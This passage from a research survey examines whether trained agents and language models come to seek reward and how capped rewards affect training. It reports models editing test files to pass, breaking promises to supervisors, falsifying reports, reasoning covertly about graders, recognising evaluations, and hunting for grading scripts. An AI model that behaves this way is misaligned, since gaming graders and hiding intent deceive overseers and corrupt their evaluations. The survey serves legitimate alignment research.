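If the starting numbers were reversed, the wish for reward would end up with 92%. Training scores would be identical in both cases. The split stops changing at the ceiling, but by then training has turned a modest initial difference into a large one. GRPO's normalization multiplies every pattern's update by the same factor, so with large groups it speeds up the process without changing the outcome. With small groups, chance also affects the outcome. Geodesic simulated runs in which two equally good options started out equally likely, and different runs settled on different options depending on what the policy happened to try in the first few updates.

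### Evidence from constructed models

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved general versions of both results for fixed patterns under continuous training. Patterns that earn less than the best average reward fade away, and among those tied for the best, a pattern that starts out more common keeps growing relative to a rarer one. The proof assumes that the patterns do not all earn the same reward, which is false when every pattern reaches the maximum.

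They also built language models that show this competition between motives. Using 1,500 example answers, they taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice correctly answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refused those labeled "Distribution: B". Bob did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels, and after this training the model responded as each character about half the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a pass/fail reward for correctness.

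After training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model could in principle still answer B questions, since they were the same questions as before, but training had removed the character that answered them. Training on B questions favored Bob instead. The same pattern appeared in three other language models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B.

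The pass mark left a large gap between the two characters' rewards because Bob refused every A question and so always failed. Selection could therefore run to completion even though no reward exceeded 1. The experiment confirms that reinforcement can select between a language model's existing behaviors without changing either of them much. It is weaker evidence about motives that arise on their own, because the researchers had written both characters into the model and each announced its name in every answer. The experiment also did not include two characters that both passed, which is the most important case for a reward ceiling.

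In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied motives that training itself had produced. They trained small networks to navigate mazes to an object of a particular color and shape, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a deduction of 0.1 for every other step. Some agents were then trained in a second stage with a different object. Brown and Young tested which of two objects each of 108 agents went for in mazes unlike those in training.

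Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as color, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

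This fits the idea that when one motive already earns most of the available reward, a new motive can add little. In these mazes, an agent that heads for anything red has nearly solved the task when the goal is a red ring. Brown and Young relate the effect to networks' known difficulties in learning new things, which could produce it without any competition between motives. Their agents were also far simpler than language models. Still, the result is evidence against treating the final reward function as a full description of what selected an agent's aims, since agents with the same last stage of training could pursue different things.

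### Reflection after selection

Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out some important influences on an AI's motives, above all reflection and deliberation, which he thinks could be the dominant cause. He argues that natural selection explains why people differ in curiosity or desire for status, but that much of human motivation comes from culture. He expects something similar in AI systems once they can reason coherently over long periods, share memories and messages, and influence their own further learning. A reward function, capped or not, has no direct effect on changes that occur after training.

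He doubts that fitness-seeking would survive much reflection. An agent with a long-term goal has strong reason to preserve that goal, unlike an agent that only wants a high score on the current task, so even a weak long-term goal might win out over fitness-seeking. The idea of reward also becomes hard to apply in unfamiliar situations, such as one where the agent controls the whole reward process.

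Real agents will probably have mixed motives, and a limited aim among them can cause trouble. Mallen gives the example of an influence-seeker that has passed its inspections and been deployed, and that will not be trained further. It must work well enough to stay deployed, but it can't gain much more influence in the near term. With its desire for near-term influence mostly satisfied, a concern for longer-term influence that was once too weak to matter might become its main reason for acting.

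## Evidence on whether trained models act on what they think the grader wants

Under the behavioral selection model, several motives would earn the same training score, so researchers cannot tell from the score which of them a real model has. To find out, they need situations where things that occurred together during training occur separately. They first created such situations for small game-playing networks that had no concept of a grader, and more recently for language models, which know what a grader is before reinforcement learning begins.

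### The older result from video games

The best-known early example, CoinRun, dates from 2021 and is now mostly of historical interest. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a small network only for reaching a coin, and it learned to run to the right. Later work suggests the coin played almost no part in what it learned. In a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make such an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the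 agent never preferred the wall at the end of the level to the coin, because it could not aim for the coin.

More varied training fixes the problem in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere. This works because in some levels the coin is away from the wall. It is much harder to separate wanting to do what the designer intends from wanting to do what the grader rewards, because the grader scores every training example, and a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on all of them.

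### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, published a way around this difficulty in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. This excludes models that have only learned a trick that scores well. If a reward-seeking model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else, its behavior should change.

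The researchers taught the model the grader's new preference through *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts written as though some claim were true. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test. The documents described only what people or graders prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so that the model could not simply copy the behavior.

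Their first attempts, which changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt the grader's favorite style because it assumes users like it too.

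The solution was to describe two parties who disagree. The researchers finetuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. The researchers measured the difference between the copies as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

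Here $p_1$ is the share of attempts that use comprehensions in the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers them, and $p_2$ is the same share in the copy trained to believe that it prefers loops. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, so the measure stays informative when a share is close to 0% or 100%. A positive gap means that behavior followed the believed preference.

To check that the method could find a known motive, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can modify: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the gap correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. For example, on short Python tasks, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The exception was the user-pleasing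 version, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think their training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader. That is plausible, but it is a reason to trust changes between versions of the same model more than the size of any single gap.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then applied the method to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming job, but to get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It must then either break the promise or leave the job unfinished. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

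| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds that the early checkpoint broke a promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second. For the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a test where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

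The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents describing the grader as favoring finished work changed little. Most of the effect came from the documents describing the grader as favoring honesty. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already expected graders to reward finished work, so only the claim that they favor honesty was new to it.

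With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below the starting rate, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing the job. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. Both copies were trained on such text, so this doesn't explain the gap between them, but the percentages are poor estimates of how often an unmodified checkpoint would break a promise.

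The late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership demanded a finished job. This is encouraging, but honesty that depends on the grader's preferences may disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading.

### How firm the rise during training is

A second experiment used choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, a control that should matter little to a programmer. They finetuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more strongly than the early one did, whichever party the grader was up against. The gaps between the other parties changed much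 less. This is the study's best evidence that the change is specific to graders, because those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

Results varied considerably around the average. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise task. On tasks that mix coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 0.17 probability that the gap between grader and users had grown. On 133 programming exercises, which the model solved in a realistic working environment, the probabilities for the three pairs with the grader were between 0.60 and 0.81. The evidence for a rise is weak on these exercises, which are closer to everyday programming than most of the other tests.

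Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. On ten of the task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 11% of the late checkpoint's answers mentioned them, compared with about 1% of the early checkpoint's. A model that remembers a preference more often will follow it more often, whatever its motives. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap toward the grader still grew. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the check rests on very few cases.

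The researchers have not yet tested cases where the grader conflicts with another authority on code, such as Python's official style guide, so training on programming may only have strengthened the association between code and graders. They also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. They say a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it. All the evidence for a rise comes from a single training run.

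### What reward hacking spreads to

Redwood Research supplied two models for a different experiment. It had trained the openly available models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, rewarding solutions that passed the tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues put the original and cheating versions through the same procedure. The table shows how many percentage points the use of comprehensions on short Python tasks moved toward the grader's preference.

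| Model | Other party | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them could not have caused the change in style. Training on one kind of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. This agrees with Redwood's independent observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly. But the figures cover only one style choice on one set of tasks. Across the other choices and tasks, the cheating models usually favored the grader more than the originals did, but on the promise task the gaps for Kimi K2.5 were small or negative, and very uncertain.

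*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, showed that rewarding a model for behavior its developers did not intend can make it misbehave in situations unrelated to the training. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat during training, partly prevents this. The permission changes what the rewarded action means in context but not the action itself, so the spread seems to depend on whether cheating counts as disobedience, which a mere habit of editing test files would not explain. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), also cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere.

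In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation. A reward compresses everything people want into one number, so very different behaviors get the same score. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may both pass if the grader checks only the final answer. They argue that once a model represents the grader as separate from the task, it can turn isolated tricks into a general strategy of looking for whatever is easier to satisfy than the task. This is a hypothesis that organizes other researchers' results. The change in gpt-oss-120b is the kind of result it predicts, but the much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 shows that the strategy does not always develop to the same degree.

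Models can also score well in unintended ways without thinking about a grader. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small grid worlds into text. Each world gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The prompts did not explain the rewards. In a boat race meant to reward progress around a circuit, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, and continued after noting that it was oscillating. In another world, every model took a short route through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. An agent that was paying attention to its supervisor would be expected to treat the two cases differently.

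Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in these worlds. As the visible reward rose, the gap between it and the hidden score widened. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before they found a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. As Turner would predict, training strengthened what the models tried first.

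### Reasoning about graders

Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, so reading it seems a more direct way to detect reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one published example, the user asks for an odd number, the prompt includes a note that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to ignore the user. The researchers chose the published transcripts by hand, so these show that such reasoning happens but not how typical it is.

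Neither rate rose between the early and late checkpoints, but the late one searched its working environment for grading scripts more often, in a quarter to a third of attempts on these tests. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of using documents, both checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the early one often leaned further. Five other prompt-based tests also gave no consistent ordering of the two checkpoints.

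The researchers attribute this to the late checkpoint reasoning more about whether it is being tested, which makes the link between a stated preference and the final action less clear. The checkpoint is also worse at following instructions in general. They concede that they would expect flat or falling signals whether or not the underlying motive had grown. They trust the document method more because it does not depend on written reasoning, which is a good argument. They also point out that it puts the checkpoints in the order they expected, but this is weak support because the study set out to test that order.

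Results from gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model, show how fragile the prompt-based tests are. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favored the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19 points. After the researchers added one line to the prompt, it leaned slightly against the grader in both comparisons. In some transcripts, the model treated the conflict as a trap and picked the answer it thought an evaluator would approve of. A model may therefore look loyal to users because it is seeking an evaluator's approval.

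*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that such reasoning increased during capability training of o3 and newer models, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that a related measure, how often the model recognizes that it is being evaluated, rose from 2% to 20.6% between the early and late checkpoints of the same o3 run.

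Metagaming does not establish a motive. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, and a person who wonders what an exam question requires may simply want to answer it properly. In a LessWrong discussion, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic doubts Schoen and Nitishinskaya's interpretation of the published transcripts. Metagaming became more common over the part of training they studied, but a reply in their defense points out that successful reward hacking stayed very rare and that they never described metagaming as harmful in itself.

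A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes a more ambiguous pattern, in which the model leans toward a bad action and often convinces itself that the developers wanted it. Such a model would consider itself obedient. Højmark and colleagues' documents address this problem by stating that the developer and the grader want different things. In some of the late checkpoint's transcripts, the model acknowledges this conflict and sides with the grader anyway.

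Models sometimes reason about graders without writing it down, according to Anthropic's published findings on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This weakens Turner's comparison between thoughts about reward and thoughts about a blue wall, because representing the grader helped this model earn reward, so training would tend to strengthen that representation.

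Evidence from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard set-up. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly interested in how the scorer of their cybersecurity test worked.

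### How the findings bear on the three views

Turner's central claim, that rewarding something does not make it the agent's goal, holds up well. The CoinRun agent shows it clearly, and the grid-world experiments show language models settling into whatever behavior was rewarded first. The o3 results are harder to reconcile with his original expectation that trained agents would not generally come to care about reward. They fit his revised position, in which language models know about reward from the start and may come to seek it. His prediction that ordinary training will not produce a system that usually chooses reward over the task and tampers with the reward signal remains largely untested. In the promise test, the late checkpoint usually left the job unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which puts reward ahead of the task. But Turner's prediction covers many tasks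 and also requires tampering, which the promise test did not measure.

The findings support one part of the view that capable agents come to pursue reward. On this view, an agent trained on many tasks could adopt a single rule of finding out what earns reward, and the models did apply invented facts about graders to tasks that the documents had not described. But the experiments did not directly test whether such agents will go on to take control of their reward, and searching for a grading script is at most a small step in that direction. The findings also do not show that all training leads to reward-seeking, since Kimi K2.5 changed far less than gpt-oss-120b after similar training.

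The selection view accounts for most of the pattern. The toy model of spreading motives roughly implies both the gradual rise during training and the sharp rise where cheating passes tests that honest work might fail. Selection also continues after capability training ends. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a commenter noticed that the released o3 scored lower than the two checkpoints and tentatively attributed this to safety training. OpenAI has also seen reasoning about reward increase again when it gave safety-trained models further capability training, though it has not studied this in depth.

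Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers, because both would follow the grader's preferences in these tests. The two would behave differently once the grader had no power over them, but the experiments did not test that situation.

The experiments also don't show how far ahead the models' concern for the grader extends, and so whether their aim has a ceiling. Every test involved a single task, and a model that wants a good mark only for that task would break the promise to the supervisor just as readily as one that wants good marks indefinitely. Redwood gave its models credit for accepted solutions, which amounts to a pass mark, and one of them still became far more responsive to its grader. This limit on the score did not prevent reward-seeking from growing, but Redwood had no comparison model trained on an unlimited score, so the effect of the limit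 is unknown.

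## Experiments in which agents were trained on bounded rewards

Redwood's experiment did not compare bounded rewards with unbounded ones. Other researchers have done so, but nearly always to find out which gave better results or steadier training. Their experiments show a good deal about how agents behave during training but little about what the agents aim at afterward.

### A safety proposal and a convenience in video games

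*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists capping rewards among possible defenses against reward hacking. A cap can remove the incentive for extreme strategies that have a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

The agenda includes two caveats. First, a cap can't prevent a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt, because this earns the same full reward as cleaning the room and takes less effort. Second, designers may have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each time step. Both problems have since appeared in experiments.

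Designers of game-playing agents were already limiting rewards at the time, for convenience. DQN, an agent that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, learned many Atari video games with the same settings. Points vary widely from game to game, so its designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that clipping reduced the variation in typical gradient size across 57 games from a factor of more than a million to almost ten thousand. Without clipping, no single step size could suit all the games.

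They then removed the clipping and rescaled the learning targets, which let the agent learn from the real points. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but clipping turns both into 1. The clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the agent trained on real points hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on real points learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy scored more in the long run, partly because both agents considered only rewards in about the next dozen seconds. Over all 57 games, the agents trained on real points did at least as well as the clipped agents on 32.

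This study measured scores and described how the agents played. The agent's indifference to ghosts shows a limit on reward carrying over into its preferences, but this was almost inevitable because the Q-learner learned its estimates from clipped rewards. Clipping limited each reward but not the total, so it changed what the agent pursued without making it seek fewer points.

### Ceilings on a flawed grader

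Limits on total reward have a clearer use when the grader is only roughly right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. In one example from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, and an over-trained model strung together phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. In another, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with one to Las Vegas, and another model praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing the prices.

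Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. They tracked the reward model's score and the *win rate*, which is how often a separate language model preferred the trained model's answer to one from the model before reinforcement learning. In some runs they capped the score. With a cap of 5, for example, any answer scoring above 5 received only 5. Lower caps held the score down and kept the win rate higher. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model had a similar effect.

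They then designed a reward that flattens gradually:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for a reference answer from the original model. The reward equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer is better than the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and one that scores three points higher gets 0.95. No answer can get more than 1. The reward rises fastest where training begins and flattens as the scores climb.

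The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of test prompts, after one pass through the training data. The rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50% |
| Reward model's score, without a limit | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Score from a reward model that averages five others | 60.7% |
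| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Saturating reward | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, although it bounds the reward at any given moment. Its limits followed a running average, so they probably rose along with the scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling between the running minimum and maximum worked well, and those limits also move. The result shows that whether a bound works depends on its form.

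Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's estimates with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to an estimated probability of about 0.8 but diverged above it. The saturating reward therefore helps by weakening the incentive where the reward model is least reliable. It did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was to keep the win rate high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

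The benefit of the saturating reward varied with the model and the training algorithm. With PPO and an unlimited reward, Llama 3.1-8B collapsed and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, while the saturating reward kept both stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unlimited reward and ended near 0.62 with the saturating one. Qwen did slightly better with the unlimited reward, at 0.84 against 0.81.

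They attribute the smaller effect under GRPO to its lack of a value function, since very large rewards make a value function hard to train. GRPO's normalization, which enlarges small differences in reward, may also contribute. If three answers to the same prompt beat the reference by 2, 3 and 4 points, the saturating reward gives them 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Normalization turns these into advantages of −1.36, +0.33 and +1.02, not far from the −1.22, 0 and +1.22 that the unbounded scores would have given.

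These experiments measured the quality of answers, mostly by having other language models judge them. Two of the researchers also checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the trained model about as often as the judge did (70.0% and 71.5% of the time, against 68.5%). The results are good evidence that a bounded reward can slow the over-optimization of a flawed score, but they are not evidence that the model ended up with a bounded aim, because Fu and colleagues never tested whether it would use a new way to raise its score. On Turner's account, the flattening reward only stopped training from strengthening whatever had pushed the score to extremes.

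### A limit on each step that did not limit the total

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered the second caveat from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in an earlier study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained language models on mathematics with a pass/fail reward for the final answer and a *process reward*, for which a second model scored each step of the reasoning by how likely it was to be correct. No step could score more than 1, but the model being trained decided how many steps to write.

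Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, learned to write a great many steps when trained with a process reward, which scores each step of a solution. In one example, the model is asked for the tenth term of a sequence and works through the problem in a few ordinary steps that score above 0.9. It then adds "steps" that consist of a single word or an emoji, which score only 0.1 to 0.2 each but bring the total reward to 146. Accuracy on a standard set of math problems was 30.6% with the pass/fail reward alone, and 11.2% after only one pass through the training data with the process reward added.

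Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step with score $r$ gets a reward of $\min(r-\eta,\,0)$. With a threshold of 0.5, a step scoring 0.9 would get 0 and a step scoring 0.2 would get −0.3. Extra steps can therefore never raise the total. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are added up over the solution, the intermediate scores cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, and the total is the first step's score however many steps follow.

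| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Pass/fail on the final answer | 30.6% |
| Pass/fail plus unlimited process reward | 11.2% |
| Pass/fail plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Pass/fail plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Pass/fail plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The limits undid the harm from the process reward and improved the result by less than one percentage point over the pass/fail reward alone. The gain was slightly over one point when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely word.

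Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and observed one aspect of behavior, solution length. They did not test whether a model trained under the limits would go back to padding if a new grader rewarded it.

### Pass/fail compared with graded rewards

Most direct comparisons of reward shapes concern whether to give partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a pass/fail reward as two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. A graded reward adds a slope, so the model earns more as it gets closer to success. The guide recommends graded rewards where partial quality is measurable, and pass/fail rewards for tasks that are inherently pass or fail, provided the model already succeeds some of the time. The model must sometimes succeed because the update needs both passes and failures in a group of attempts.

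The guide also describes a search agent trained on a graded reward that went wrong. The reward was an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the agent's answer shares with a reference answer. Partial credit produced the variation in rewards that training needed. But the reward did not require the agent to base its answer on evidence or to limit its searches. Although the reward could not exceed 1, the agent began to flood its tools with requests until its performance collapsed.

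*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, training a model with about 3 billion parameters twice and changing only the reward. One version earned 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and the other earned the F1 score. On the same five tests, graded by exact match, the exact-match version averaged 48.0 and the F1 version 48.2. The F1 version did better on two of the tests, by 1.2 and 1.8 points, so it must have scored about two points lower in total on the other three.

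*R3S* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, rewarded a model for translating problems. In the pass/fail version, a translation passed if at least one attempt to solve it succeeded. The graded version gave full credit if the translated problem was nearly as solvable as the English original, and half credit if it was less solvable but not impossible. Average accuracy outside English was 47.4% with the pass/fail reward and 46.8% with the graded one, a small difference. *R3S* attributes the pass/fail reward's advantage to noise in the measured success rate, which is based on only a few attempts per translation and is therefore too rough to justify finer distinctions.

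*Echo-N1* (2025) found a larger benefit from coarse rewards in empathetic conversation, a task without a right answer. Its reward model estimates the probability that a response is better than a reference, the same quantity as Fu and colleagues' saturating reward. Turning that probability into a discrete verdict gave better results than using it directly and delayed reward hacking. The paper's explanation is that people judge which of two answers is better and rarely think in calibrated probabilities, so small differences in the estimate carry little information and are easy to exploit.

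Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a reward model while that model is still learning. In one task, an agent decides where to look in a cluttered image so that a classifier can recognize a digit. A pass/fail reward for correct recognition made learning slow because it didn't reflect how confident the classifier was. A clipped reward that rose linearly with the classifier's confidence made training faster and more stable than either pass/fail or logarithmic rewards.

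All of these comparisons measured performance, and *Echo-N1* also tracked when hacking began. In three of them, the graded reward was an F1 score, a translation grade or a probability, each of which has a maximum of 1, like the pass/fail reward. Those three comparisons therefore provide no evidence about how the effects of bounded and unbounded rewards differ.

### A need that the agent could satisfy by itself

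The most detailed experiment on a bounded reward and tampering is in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint from Northeastern University. Metoyer tested whether a ceiling keeps an agent from exploiting a reward modeled on bodily needs. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that reward is the reduction of a drive, such as hunger, and that an organism seeking it keeps its body near a stable state. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, among others, have argued that such bounded objectives would be safer targets for AI because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

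The agents were small networks that PPO trained in MiniGrid, a standard collection of grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, and less if it takes longer. Metoyer added a second reward for satisfying three needs: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, which is 0.75 at the start. The reward at each step is the drop in the drive, so the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

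$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0 - D_T \;\le\; 0.75$$

The agent gains reward when it relieves a need and loses the same amount when it lets the need grow back, so no sequence of actions can earn more than 0.75. Discounting does not raise this limit. The reward resembles Gao and colleagues' Delta, whose rewards also cancel.

In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a way to cheat by making one of its seven actions, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to zero. An agent that pressed it at the start collected the whole 0.75 at once. It could get no more reward this way, but it could still go on to the goal for the much larger task reward. To check that finishing the task still earned more reward than failing, Metoyer computed the rewards for 200 layouts of each task. A failed episode can earn at most 0.75. In the settings with the reset action, the best successful route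 found on each layout earned at least 1.46 after discounting and used the reset once or twice.

PPO did not find these routes. In DoorKey, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 with the same random starting points and no reset. In KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, none of the 20 runs with the reset action solved the task, while all 20 without it did. The agents with the reset action collected 93–96% of the 0.75 available and little else. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and the average episode ran nearly to the time limit.

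These agents' policies remained nearly random, so they do not suggest that the agents were content, with their needs met and no interest in the goal. Entropy, a measure of randomness, is at most 1.95 nats for a choice among seven actions, and the median for these agents was between 1.84 and 1.94. They had learned something about when to press the reset. They pressed it on 6–10% of steps if their needs grew slowly and on 19–27% if their needs grew fast, whereas a random agent would press it on 14%. But they had not learned the task. Nearly all of them reached the goal by chance early in training, and only 7 of the 77 that reached it and later failed showed signs of having partly learned to reach it.

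Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and probably earns most of the available reward. Each press is also rewarded immediately, while the agent reaches the goal only rarely and by accident, so the frequent small rewards may mask the signal from the goal when PPO normalizes its advantages. The first part of this explanation fits how a ceiling weakens training pressure once almost any behavior comes close to it. The second part doesn't depend on a ceiling. In an earlier experiment, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent rewarded for novelty a television and an action that changed its channel. That reward had no cap, and the television also slowed learning drastically.

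A charge for each press restored the task, as these results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs show.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 | 0% |

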